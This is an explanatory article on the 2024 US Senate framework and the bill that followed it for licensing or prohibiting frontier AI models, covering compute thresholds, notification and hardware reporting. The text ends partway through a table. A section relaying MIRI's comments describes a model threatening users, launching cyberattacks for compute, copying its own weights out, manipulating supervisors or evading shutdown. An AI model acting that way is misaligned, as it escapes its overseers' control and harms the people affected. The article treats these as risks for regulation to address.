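# Notification and Licensing of Frontier AI in the 2024 Romney–Reed–Moran–King Framework and the Bill That Followed

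## What the two documents are and where they came from

The Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks is a two-page proposal for federal control over the most powerful artificial intelligence models. US Senators Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas) and Angus King (I-Maine) published it on April 16, 2024. They wanted to keep AI from helping anyone build biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons, and they left fraud, bias, disinformation and lost jobs to other legislation. On December 19, 2024, the same four and Maggie Hassan (D-New Hampshire) introduced a bill based on the framework, S. 5616, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill had the same purpose, but it would have let a developer release a model unless a government office prohibited it, whereas the framework would have required a license before release.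 Neither became law.

Both texts are about "frontier models", the usual name for the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the moment. Such a model is a very large set of numbers, which a computer adjusts repeatedly while it processes text, images or other data, until the results are useful. This process is called training, and the total number of arithmetic operations it takes is the training compute. The senators used training compute to identify frontier models and set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

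Setting a threshold by the number of operations used to train a model has practical advantages for a lawmaker. Models trained with more compute have in general been more capable, so the number is a rough indicator of ability. A developer can also estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the run, before there is a model to test. Few organizations can afford runs of this size. Rick Stevens, a computer scientist and an associate director of the Department of Energy's Argonne National Laboratory, told the Senate's energy committee that state-of-the-art systems took millions of dollars of computing time and large research teams that only a few institutions had (*Testimony of Rick Stevens*, 2023). A high threshold therefore exempts nearly every university and start-up. But compute measures the resources used in training, and only indirectly reflects what the model can do, which was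 the senators' concern. A better training method could produce a dangerous model with fewer operations, and a huge model might be harmless. The senators partly allowed for this by adding a test of what the model can do and by asking for regular review of the threshold.

### Notification, license and prohibition

A duty of notification only requires someone to tell the government something. A traveler who flies into the United States with more than $10,000 in cash has to declare it, but doesn't need permission to bring it in. A license is permission that someone must get before acting. A new driver needs a license from the state before driving, and an applicant who never hears back still may not drive. Under a power to prohibit, an activity is allowed unless the government bans it. A toy company can sell a new toy without federal approval, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission can ban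 the toy if it proves hazardous.

A license differs from a power to prohibit mostly in what happens when the government does nothing. If an agency is slow, short of staff or unsure, a product can't be released under a licensing rule but can be under a prohibition rule. A rule that requires only notification informs officials but doesn't itself let them stop a release, though it may give them time to prepare or to find another law that applies.

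The framework would require developers to give notice before training a model and to get a license before releasing it. Under the bill, they would notify the government when they wanted to release a model, not before training it, and the government could then prohibit the release.

### The hearings of September 2023

Romney and Hassan were working on the subject together before either document existed. Hassan chaired a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats, and Romney was its senior Republican. On September 19, 2023, they heard three witnesses on AI, drones and quantum computing. In the printed record of the hearing, the U.S. Senate's *Advanced Technology* (2023), Romney says he is "in the camp of being more terrified about AI". He listed ideas that others had brought to him: an international agreement, a separate federal agency, tracking of powerful chips, and a trial period in which experts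 would probe each new generation of AI before its public or open-source release. The launch might stay limited until the developer had corrected the flaws they found. The trial period is close to the license he proposed seven months later.

The most detailed plan came from Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, who had earlier worked on technology at the National Security Council. Alstott argued that the government needed to oversee hardware, training and release. Owners of computing clusters with more than about 10,000 advanced chips would report and secure them, and check who was running very large computations on them. Developers of the largest models would guard them against theft and leaks. An independent assessor would check whether a model threatened national security before training, at intervals during it and just before release, much as the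 Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches. A model that failed could be held back until its developer fixed it.

The framework has the same three parts as Alstott's list, in the same order, whether or not the senators' staff worked from it. The framework lacks his checks during training, his proposed safe harbor for companies that share safety problems with one another and the government, and his two measures on gene synthesis (making DNA to order).

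Alstott also supplied the main argument for a new law. He said that most uses of AI already fall under some agency, such as the Department of Transportation for self-driving cars and the Department of Health and Human Services for medical software. But no part of government, he said, had clear authority to step in if someone were making or releasing an AI "that is predictably going to get millions of people killed". The senators cited this testimony in their letter, and a version of the point became one of the bill's findings.

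Romney told the witnesses that he understood about half of their recommendations and that it was unreasonable to expect senators to work out safeguards stage by stage and write them into a bill. He said a chief executive would first put someone in charge and let that person hire the experts. Both documents reflect that preference. The framework gives the work to an unnamed "oversight entity", and the bill leaves the design of the tests and standards mostly to officials.

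Another witness, Dewey Murdick, who ran Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found the biological threat less pressing than Alstott did. He said the information barrier to making dangerous pathogens was already extremely low, so other measures, such as screening DNA sequences, were probably a higher priority. He also raised the idea of a license, modeled on the driver's license, that people would need to qualify for to work with a certain type of AI system, whereas the framework would license developers.

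### The evidence in the senators' letter

Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King sent the framework with a letter to the Senate's AI working group, which consisted of Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. In the copy published by Senator Jack Reed's office (2024), the case for acting takes up about two pages and 28 footnotes. Much of it cites concerns raised by the Departments of Defense and State, the intelligence agencies, a national commission on AI, and senior officials from the Department of Energy, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Counterterrorism Center. On cyberattacks, it quotes FBI Director Christopher Wray and a Department of Homeland Security assessment, both of which predicted that AI would make attackers faster and more capable.

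A list like that is good evidence that people with access to intelligence were worried. It is weaker evidence about what any particular model could do, since a lot of it concerns the future. For example, the letter quotes Stevens's warning that a few people working in secret with strong enough AI might one day create a new kind of chemical, biological or cyber weapon. The warning is a short passage in his eight pages of testimony, and he spends most of the rest calling for a national AI program on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

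The senators also cited research by scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, who found that language models could assist with chemical and biological work and raised concerns about misuse. They cited work from RAND, the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, and a group with ties to MIT and Harvard suggesting that certain models could help with developing a bioweapon or carrying out an attack. On dirty bombs, the senators relied on a 2023 article by Matt Korda, who had coaxed instructions out of a publicly available model. Korda acknowledged that his first results contained information broadly available online, and added that further questions produced more precise estimates.

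That concession touches the weak point of the argument, which is how much a model adds to what a determined person could find anyway. Alstott had told the subcommittee that RAND was still running an experiment on this question, in which some teams planned a biological attack with AI and others without it. RAND published the results in January 2024, three months before the letter, and reported no statistically significant difference in how viable the two sets of plans were. The senators cited only a 2023 RAND report.

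The null result does less damage to the senators' case than it might seem. They admitted that a dedicated person could already find much of the information online, but they worried about a single tool that collects it and gives it to a non-expert who types simple questions. They were also legislating for later systems. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the press release from Senator Jack Reed's office that accompanied the letter, limited the framework to models "still yet to be developed". The result is a reason to doubt the danger of the 2023 models, but it is little evidence about models trained with far more compute, for which the senators had only expert judgment. The bill takes up the underlying question, because its evaluation measures risk against what a person could do without the model.

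### Executive Order 14110

Part of the framework was already federal policy when the senators published it. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI. According to the senators' summary, the order required developers to tell the Department of Commerce about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies that acquired, developed or possessed very large computing clusters also had to report, as did cloud providers when a training run for one of the most advanced models involved foreign persons. The order also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidance on testing for cyber and biological harms, and the Department of Energy to build tools for assessing weapons-related risks.

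The reporting rules in Order 14110 required companies to report but not to get approval before continuing. The senators adopted the order's compute threshold for models and suggested using its threshold for large computing clusters too. They went further by proposing mandatory safeguards and a license. They also asked for a "permanent framework", which mattered because a president can revoke an executive order at any time, while only Congress can repeal a statute. President Donald Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, ending its reporting rules after less than fifteen months.

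### The framework and the bill in brief

The framework proposes rules for hardware, development, and deployment. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI would report big purchases or heavy use and vet their customers, especially foreign ones. A developer would notify the oversight entity before training a frontier model, build in safeguards against the four listed risks, and meet cybersecurity standards to prevent theft or leaks. To deploy the model, the developer would submit it for evaluation and obtain a license, whose grade would determine how widely the developer could share it. The senators offered four options for the oversight entity: a new interagency body modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks; the Department of Commerce; the Department of Energy; or a new agency.

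The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) turns this outline into ten sections of statute. An Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce, led by a Senate-confirmed official, would run the system. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud providers would check the identity of foreign customers, owners of the largest data centers would report their locations, and developers would follow standards for cybersecurity and red-teaming (attacking their own models to find flaws). Before releasing a model, a developer would run an evaluation designed by the Office and submit the results. The Office could then review the model within 90 days and prohibit its release. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would face up to ten years in prison, and other violations would bring fines of up to $1 million a day. The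 bill also adds radiological threats to the framework's four risks.

In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, a release from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, the sponsors described the evaluation as a "take-home test" and promised a "presumption of approval". The title also changed, from mitigating extreme risks to preserving American dominance, probably in part for the incoming Trump administration, which Romney named in the release as an audience he hoped to reach.

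### From letter to lapsed bill

The senators asked for comments on the framework by May 17, 2024. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, wrote a response dated that day, *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). MIRI praised the effort but wanted the scope widened to cover AI systems that escape their operators' control as well as people who misuse them.

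The working group to which the senators had written released its own policy roadmap on May 15, two days before the comments were due, according to Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024). The roadmap largely sidestepped AI's possible threat to human life, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). Romney told the newspaper in June that no US regulation yet restricted the kinds of action that could lead to such consequences, and that he and others wanted such regulation.

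The bill followed on December 19. Moran said that it took in feedback from the tech industry, government and others. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where it stayed. The American Institute of Physics tracker, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), lists only the introduction under actions. The bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025. The sponsors probably did not expect it to pass before then. Romney called it a starting point for discussion, and Brad Carson, the president of an advocacy group, said in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senators intro bipartisan AI bill to mitigate existential risks* that it gave the next Congress a launchpad.

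Romney had decided not to run again, and his term ended on the day the bill lapsed. Reed, Moran, King and Hassan stayed in the Senate, but none of them appears to have reintroduced the bill by early October 2026. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as defunct in its entry *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). In November 2025, other senators announced a separate resolution on a similar theme, which affirms the importance of the American lead in AI (Senator Chris Coons's office, *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America’s artificial intelligence dominance*, 2025).

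Senators reintroduced another 2024 AI bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, which is built around voluntary standards and testbeds. None of the new version's four sponsors belonged to the Romney group, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* reported. The idea of stopping a release returned in a separate draft by Senate negotiators, which would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Stan (2026) described the draft in September 2026 in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

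## Which models and which risks are covered

The framework and the bill would each place obligations on developers only for models that meet its definition. *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), as reproduced by AGORA, requires a frontier model to meet two tests, one of training compute and one of ability or purpose. The bill keeps both tests, rewords the second and adds a third about access.

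| | Framework (April 2024) | Bill (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Ability or purpose | General-purpose and able to do many kinds of task, or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development | General-purpose and able to do many kinds of task, or designed to produce outputs relating to biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities |
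| Access | No test | Accessible to users in the United States |
| Who is a developer | No definition | Anyone who develops, trains, fine-tunes or creates a covered model, or takes steps to start training one |
| Changes to the definition | Regular reevaluation of the compute threshold | At least every two years, the Secretary of Commerce recommends any changes to Congress |

The test of ability or purpose excludes very little. Any widely used chatbot counts as general-purpose. The alternative, being designed for biology or another listed field, seems meant for specialized tools such as models that design proteins. But these tools would also need more than 10^26 operations to qualify. Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates the computing used by AI models, found no publicly disclosed biology models above a tenth of that amount. So coverage would depend on the computing threshold in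 nearly every case. The main exception would be a very large model with one ordinary use, such as making video.

### Models that nobody can use yet

Under the bill's access test, a Chinese company whose model Americans can download would be covered, while a company that offered its model only abroad would not. The framework left this question open.

Read literally, this test excludes a model until users have access to it. But the bill as the U.S. Senate printed it requires developers to follow red-teaming standards that deal only with reducing risk "during the development and training of such models", and to evaluate a model before deploying it. On that reading, neither duty could apply in time.

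A court would probably avoid that result. The bill counts as a developer anyone who takes steps to start a training run of a covered model, which makes sense only if a model can be covered before it exists. The drafters evidently meant models that a developer plans to offer to Americans, but a few more words would have made this clear. Without them, a company facing fines of up to $1 million a day could dispute the point in court.

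The bill does not make clear whether it covers a model that a company trains for its own use and never releases, because it does not define "users". If the company's employees count, the company would have to follow the standards for red-teaming and cybersecurity. If only outsiders count, the model would be exempt, however capable it is. Either way, the bill would not require an evaluation, because it defines "deploy" as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody. The framework is clearer, because developers would give notice before any training run of that size, whether or not they planned to release the model.

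### People who modify a covered model

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, usually to suit it to a particular job. The framework does not mention it. Under the bill, anyone who fine-tunes a covered model is a developer of that model, however little computing they use or however little they change the model.

Suppose a small software firm downloads a covered model whose weights (its trained parameters) are public, and fine-tunes it to summarize hospital records. The compute test is based on the total used to make the model, presumably including the original training, so the firm's version is also a covered model. The firm would have to apply the government's red-teaming standards, guard weights much like those anyone can download, and report on both. To sell the model to hospitals, it would also have to run the government's evaluation, submit the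 findings and face a possible review. The same requirements would seem to apply to a customer who fine-tuned a model through the original developer's cloud service without holding the weights. This is hard to reconcile with the bill's opening statement that new requirements should not bar new entrants.

Still, there are good reasons to regulate some people who fine-tune existing models. MIRI (2024) warned the senators that anyone with a model's weights can quickly and cheaply undo its safety training through further fine-tuning. Someone who removes the safeguards and republishes the model has released a more dangerous version than the one officials reviewed.

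Commenting on California's plans for frontier AI, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) suggested in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* that officials can treat similar models as one where a rule would only produce duplicate paperwork, but that rules against particular dangers may have to cover modified versions. That distinction would help here, since the hospital firm would have few duties and the person who removed the safeguards would have to do an evaluation. According to Epoch AI, discussions in the European Union were heading toward something similar, with no separate duties for a fine-tuned version unless the changes significantly altered the model's risk.

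### How quickly the threshold ages

MIRI's other criticism of the definition concerned the number itself. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. MIRI told the senators that the amount halves about every eight months, so the threshold would probably have to come down over time. From the framework's publication in April 2024 to December 2026 is 32 months, which makes four halvings:

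10^26 × (1/2)^4 = 10^26 ÷ 16 ≈ 6 × 10^24

On this estimate, a developer at the end of 2026 needs only about 6 × 10^24 operations to match a model that would have needed 10^26 when the senators wrote. That is about one-sixteenth of the threshold, so the developer would have no obligations.

The eight-month figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023, which measured how well language models predicted the text of standard collections, to estimate how much less compute newer models needed to do equally well. Their 95 percent confidence interval ran from about 5 to 14 months. At 14 months per halving, 10^26 would shrink only to about 2 × 10^25 by December 2026, and at 5 months it would shrink to about 10^24. They measured only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns from a huge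 body of text. Much of the progress since 2023 has come from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

Estimates that include newer models show faster algorithmic progress but are less certain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compared the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of a benchmark index with the least compute, and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. It forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, replied that this overestimated the rate, though he thought that estimates from pre-training alone underestimated it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found annual reductions from twofold to 400-fold, with a median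 of about tenfold, and called the method quite unreliable.

The halving may also not be steady. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributed 72 percent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better way of dividing compute between a model's size and its training data. If progress comes in rare jumps, a schedule that lowers the threshold every eight months would be too strict for years and then suddenly too loose.

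If officials lowered the 10^26 threshold in line with the tenfold estimate, it would fall to about 2 × 10^23 over the same 32 months. At least 324 models had probably exceeded 10^23 by May 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Regulating hundreds of models would go far beyond what the senators proposed.

In April 2024, no one knew what abilities a model at the 10^26 threshold would have. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) pointed out that none of the largest existing models reached 10^26, and called the number arbitrary. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above it was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the tradeoffs in setting a threshold. One above the frontier covers models whose abilities are hard to predict, one at the frontier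 may come too late for some dangerous abilities, and one below it is the most cautious but may burden developers needlessly. The senators chose a threshold above the frontier. That was reasonable for a law about models "still yet to be developed", but it left them with no existing model to check the number against.

### Which models are above it now

Nobody outside the companies can say how many models exceed 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reported two public models above that threshold in April 2025 and forecast 12 to 38 by the end of 2026, with a median of 24, and 45 to 148 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending on investment and the number of competing companies. Both forecasts leave out fine-tuned versions, which the bill would include.

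Outsiders can identify far fewer models. Epoch AI's estimates put Grok-3 and its successor Grok 4 above the threshold and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Many leading models of 2026 have no public compute estimate. In a table Epoch AI published that year, the compute column is blank for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored about 161 on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. A notification rule would at least give the government the developers' own figures.

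Where Epoch AI does have compute estimates, they sit awkwardly with the idea that the threshold picks out the most capable models:

| Model | Developer and release | Estimated training compute | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI, July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot, January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek, April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.7 |

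The margins of error on the four models' scores overlap, so it is safest to treat the models as about equal. Yet xAI used about 86 times as much compute as Moonshot. The bill would have put duties on xAI but not on the two Chinese companies, even though Americans can download the Chinese models. Lowering the threshold to MIRI's 6 × 10^24 would have covered DeepSeek-V4-Pro and narrowly excluded Kimi K2.5.

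GPT-5 is the most telling case, because it was state of the art at release. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how OpenAI probably used less compute to train it than to train its predecessor. Until late 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made post-training so productive that a developer could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. Under pressure from competitors, OpenAI applied these methods to a smaller model instead of waiting until it could use them at full scale.

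The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and if the true figure were 50 percent higher, the model would be almost exactly at the threshold. Epoch AI also thought GPT-5 was an exception and expected the next generation to use more compute than GPT-4.5. But an agency applying the senators' definition in August 2025 might well have had no authority over the newest and strongest model on the market.

The framework and the bill both count the operations used to train a model, but neither explains what belongs in the total. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asked whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute that went into the large one. If that compute isn't counted, a developer could pass on much of a covered model's ability to a model well under the threshold.

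### Compute as a first filter

The best defense of the threshold is that it only has to identify which models deserve a closer look. Arnold and Bernardo called compute "an excellent initial filter". They noted that a speed limit of 65 miles per hour is also arbitrary next to one of 66, yet governments still set speed limits. A developer usually knows whether a run will come near 10^26, since most runs fall well above or below it. The threshold is also hard to evade, because models trained with more compute still tend to perform better than others given the same computing power to answer questions. History partly supports Arnold and Bernardo, since Ho and colleagues found that growth in compute had contributed more to the improvement of language models than better algorithms had.

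Tests of ability come closer than compute to measuring what lawmakers care about. MIRI hoped that ability thresholds would eventually replace compute thresholds, but conceded that nobody can yet know what a model will be able to do until it has been trained. This is a strong argument for a compute threshold in the framework, under which developers would notify the government before training. It is a weaker argument for one in the bill, which requires notice only once the model exists and can be tested. Even so, the government would need a simple way to decide who has to run the tests, and compute is probably the best one available. But under the bill, a model below the threshold would never undergo the test that would show whether it is dangerous.

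A compute threshold needs regular adjustment, and the bill's process for this is the weakest part of its definition. Arnold and Bernardo called updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, and MIRI wanted the regulator to be able to change the threshold quickly. Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could only recommend changes, at least once every two years, and Congress would have to pass a law to adopt them. MIRI originally estimated that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of eight in two years, the longest gap the bill allows between recommendations, and passing a law would take more time.

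The sponsors had a reason to keep the power in Congress. An agency that can redefine its own jurisdiction might extend a law about weapons to everyday chatbots. Arnold and Bernardo took that fear seriously, and their answer was to let the agency make changes within a stated purpose. The bill already has a basis for such a limit, because the Secretary's recommendations must rest on the ability of models to pose the listed risks. The sponsors could have let the Secretary change the threshold on that basis and let Congress overrule the change.

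The threshold might also need to rise over time, since the number of models above 10^26 keeps growing and many may turn out to be harmless. Kumar and Manning examined a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of that run, it would add about 15 new models a year through 2028, a steady load for a small office. They added that the merit of this approach depends on whether danger comes from a model's absolute compute or from its place relative to the frontier. For weapons, absolute compute surely matters more, because a model that could help someone make a pathogen is no safer when a rival trains a bigger one. Yet Epoch AI expects abilities that appear at the frontier to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. If so, any threshold aimed at the largest models would give the government little more than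 a short head start.

### The listed risks

Both documents limit officials to a short list of risks. The framework's evaluation would consider only whether a model had sufficient safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. The bill adds radiological risks. Its red-teaming standards may address only the listed risks, and the Office may not require developers to test for other risks or prohibit a release because of them. Officials could not block a model's release because it was biased, invaded privacy or spread false information.

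The sponsors limited the framework to the largest models mainly for economic reasons. Senator Jack Reed's office said in a press release that new rules should protect America's competitive edge and avoid discouraging innovation, and promised safeguards for only the very largest models. The senators were concerned about misuse by foreign adversaries, terrorists and less sophisticated criminals. GovTech reported that in their letter they asked for any comprehensive framework to also include measures against catastrophic risks, but they did not propose a complete AI law themselves.

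The short list also has practical advantages. An official who can block a product's release needs a standard that the company can understand in advance and contest afterward. The government has specialists in pathogens, nuclear weapons and computer security who can judge whether a model's answers would help an attacker, but it has no comparable experts on questions such as how much political bias is too much. A short list also makes it harder for an administration to use the review against a company it dislikes, which probably made the proposal easier for senators of both parties to support. Both documents leave room for later additions, since officials would study new risks and report on them to Congress.

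### Harm from a model's own conduct

MIRI's main objection was that the senators had considered only what people might do with a model, and had overlooked harm that its developer and user never intended. It cited Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened users in 2023. The harm was minor, but Microsoft hadn't wanted or expected it, and MIRI argued that such failures would matter more as models became more capable and independent. It gave the examples of a model launching a cyberattack to get more computing resources, copying its own weights to another machine, or manipulating the people supervising it. OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntary commitments to test for dangers of this kind.

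MIRI therefore asked the senators to require tests for what it called model autonomy, both during development and before release. A check at release comes in time to prevent misuse, because people need access to a model before they can misuse it, but a model that acts on its own could do damage while its developer is still training it or using it internally. MIRI also wanted cybersecurity standards to guard against a model copying itself out of the developer's systems, as well as against human thieves.

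The sponsors did not add model autonomy to the bill. The "cyber" category may cover part of the danger, since a model that breaks into a network on its own has surely produced outputs that pose a cyber risk. The bill's definition of red-teaming also mentions "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", but only in connection with the listed risks. However, the evaluation compares a model with what a person could do without one, which is poorly suited to harm that no person set out to cause. A model that deceived a supervisor or evaded a shutdown would fall outside the list unless its behavior led to one of the listed threats.

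The main argument for leaving autonomy out is that it is hard to test. To test for misuse, experts choose the most dangerous actions and see whether a person with the model can carry them out. To test for autonomy, they would need to know the full range of what the model can do, and MIRI acknowledged that there was no settled science for measuring this. A government would struggle to defend banning a release on such evidence, which is a good reason to leave autonomy out of the grounds for a prohibition. The difficulty of testing is a much weaker reason to bar the Office from requiring any autonomy test, because developers could have reported their results, and officials could have learned from them, before anyone had to decide what result should stop a release.

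## What developers and chip sellers owe before a model is released

A company that builds a frontier model spends months renting chips, collecting data, training and testing before any outsider uses it. The framework imposed duties throughout that period, starting before the first training run. The bill made the duties on safety work and security more specific but dropped the requirement to notify the government before a training run.

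### Notice of a training run

The framework covers notice in one sentence. According to AGORA's copy, a developer would notify the oversight entity while developing a frontier model and before starting any training run. The senators did not specify how far ahead the notice had to arrive, what it had to contain, or whether a company making dozens of trial runs had to report each one. The developer would not need permission to train, so it could start as soon as it had sent the notice.

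The Department of Commerce worked out such a reporting duty in more detail. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) covered planned training as well as training already under way. Commerce surveyed the companies in January 2024 and proposed a standing rule in September, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). Every quarter, a company would report any model above the threshold that it was developing or planned to develop within six months. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. Under the order, the government wanted to know how the company protected the training process, who held the weights, and what red-teaming had found, including whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or could copy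 itself.

Quarterly reports are convenient for companies, but if a company decided in April to start a training run in May, the bureau might not hear of it until the quarter had ended, with the run well under way. The framework would require notice before the run, though perhaps only shortly before unless Congress set a minimum notice period. That requirement would also have rested on a statute, whereas Commerce's rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked the order behind it.

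The sponsors did not publicly explain why the bill dropped this notice and kept only the one before release. Companies may have objected to it because they guard their training plans closely. Moran said the sponsors had taken in feedback from the tech industry.

The Office might have been able to restore part of the duty. It would design the procedures for developers to report on their safety and security work, and the Secretary of Commerce could set the timelines. Because the bill treats a company as a developer as soon as it takes steps to start a training run, the Office could have tried to require a compliance report at that point. But a company might have answered with a general statement that its staff followed the standards, without naming a model or a date.

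### Safeguards and security during development

The framework made its safeguards and cybersecurity standards mandatory but left Congress to decide whether to require reporting on them. Developers "could be required" to describe the steps they had taken.

The bill makes that option a requirement. Within a year of enactment, the Office would issue standards for red-teaming and "other appropriate techniques", which developers would have to apply during development and training and then report on. The standards could cover the choice of training data. For example, the Office might require a developer to remove detailed laboratory instructions for growing dangerous viruses from the data before training. This could be more durable than training a finished model to refuse requests for them because, as MIRI warned the senators, further training can cheaply undo the refusals.

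The sponsors made these standards sound milder than they were. According to the Office of Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan “Preserving American Dominance in AI Act”* (2024), the bill would help developers "identify red-teaming best practices". The bill does let the AI Safety Institute offer voluntary advice and technical assistance, but a developer that ignored the red-teaming standards would face the same daily fines as one that broke any other rule in the bill.

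The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal body that helps protect civilian networks, would write new cybersecurity standards or choose existing ones to protect model weights and other sensitive information. It would consult the National Security Agency, which has expertise in foreign espionage. Unlike the red-teaming standards, these have no deadline, and developers would have no federal security standard to meet under the bill until the agency set one.

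The bill expressly allows the Office to set up ways of verifying that developers have carried out the cybersecurity standards. It has no similar provision for red-teaming, for which the Office would receive the developer's own report. MIRI had asked the senators to require outside audits of both safety and security, on the principle that AI companies should not evaluate themselves, but the sponsors did not take that advice, at least on red-teaming.

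### Chips, cloud services and data centers

A developer that wants to hide a training run still needs a huge number of chips, which it usually buys or rents from another company. Under the framework, officials could compare reports from hardware sellers and cloud companies with developers' notices. If a cloud company reported that a customer had rented 100,000 chips for AI work and no developer had given notice, officials would know whom to contact.

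The bill contains no such cross-check. It places one hardware duty on owners of data centers and another on sellers of chips and cloud computing.

The owner of a covered data center would report their name and the center's location. The bill leaves out the total computing power of each cluster, which Order 14110 had required. Neither would have given officials a running record of who was using the machines. The Office would know where the largest sites were, which would help in an emergency or in deciding which buildings most needed protection from spies, but it could not tell from the reports whether a site was training a frontier model or running a search engine.

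The bill defines a covered data center as machines in one place with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, the same figure as in Order 14110. At that speed, a model reaches the bill's compute threshold in under two weeks:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

No real run sustains the theoretical maximum, because chips wait for data and for one another, and some fail. The run would take about 23 days at half the maximum and about 35 days at a third.

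The bill does not specify the length of the numbers being processed, and a chip does more operations per second on shorter ones, so converting the figure into a number of chips requires an assumption. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models when the senators were writing, peaks at about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so about 100,000 of them would reach the threshold. The H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so 50,000 would be enough. Both counts are far above the roughly 10,000 advanced chips at which Alstott had wanted owners to start reporting.

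A developer willing to accept a longer training run could therefore train a covered model in a data center that nobody had to register. The table is based on an assumed speed of 10^15 operations per second for each chip.

| Chips in the data center | Time for 10^26 operations at full speed | Time at one-third speed | Must the owner register it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 116 days | 347 days | No |
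| 30,000 | 39 days | 116 days | No |
| 100,000 | 12 days | 35 days | Yes |

A training run of nearly a year is probably too slow for a company racing its competitors, but four months on 30,000 chips is not, so the registry could miss some of the runs that matter. The comparison also changes with each generation of chips, since fewer of the newer ones are needed to reach the threshold.

The bill's other hardware duty is "know your customer", a phrase from the rules requiring banks to establish who owns or controls an account. Sellers of advanced chips and providers of cloud computing would record a foreign customer's name, internet address, ultimate owners, and the location where it would use the product. They would also report customers or transactions that might threaten national security.

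This duty is broader than the framework's because it applies to any amount of hardware, while the framework covered only large amounts. A student in Brazil who rents one server for a class project would fall under the bill's standards unless the Office wrote in an exemption. The duty is also narrower, because the bill's checks apply only to foreign persons, and the bill counts anyone in the United States and any company organized under US law as American. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips through a Delaware subsidiary, and the standards would not require the cloud provider to ask who owned the subsidiary, though they would require it to ask a foreign customer about ownership.

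### One training run under each text

Suppose an American company rents 100,000 H100-class chips from a cloud provider to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, double the threshold. At a third of the chips' maximum speed, the main training run takes about ten weeks. The company then spends two months on further training while its employees try the model, and another month on the evaluation it needs before release.

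| Month | What the company does | What the government knows under the framework | What the government knows under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
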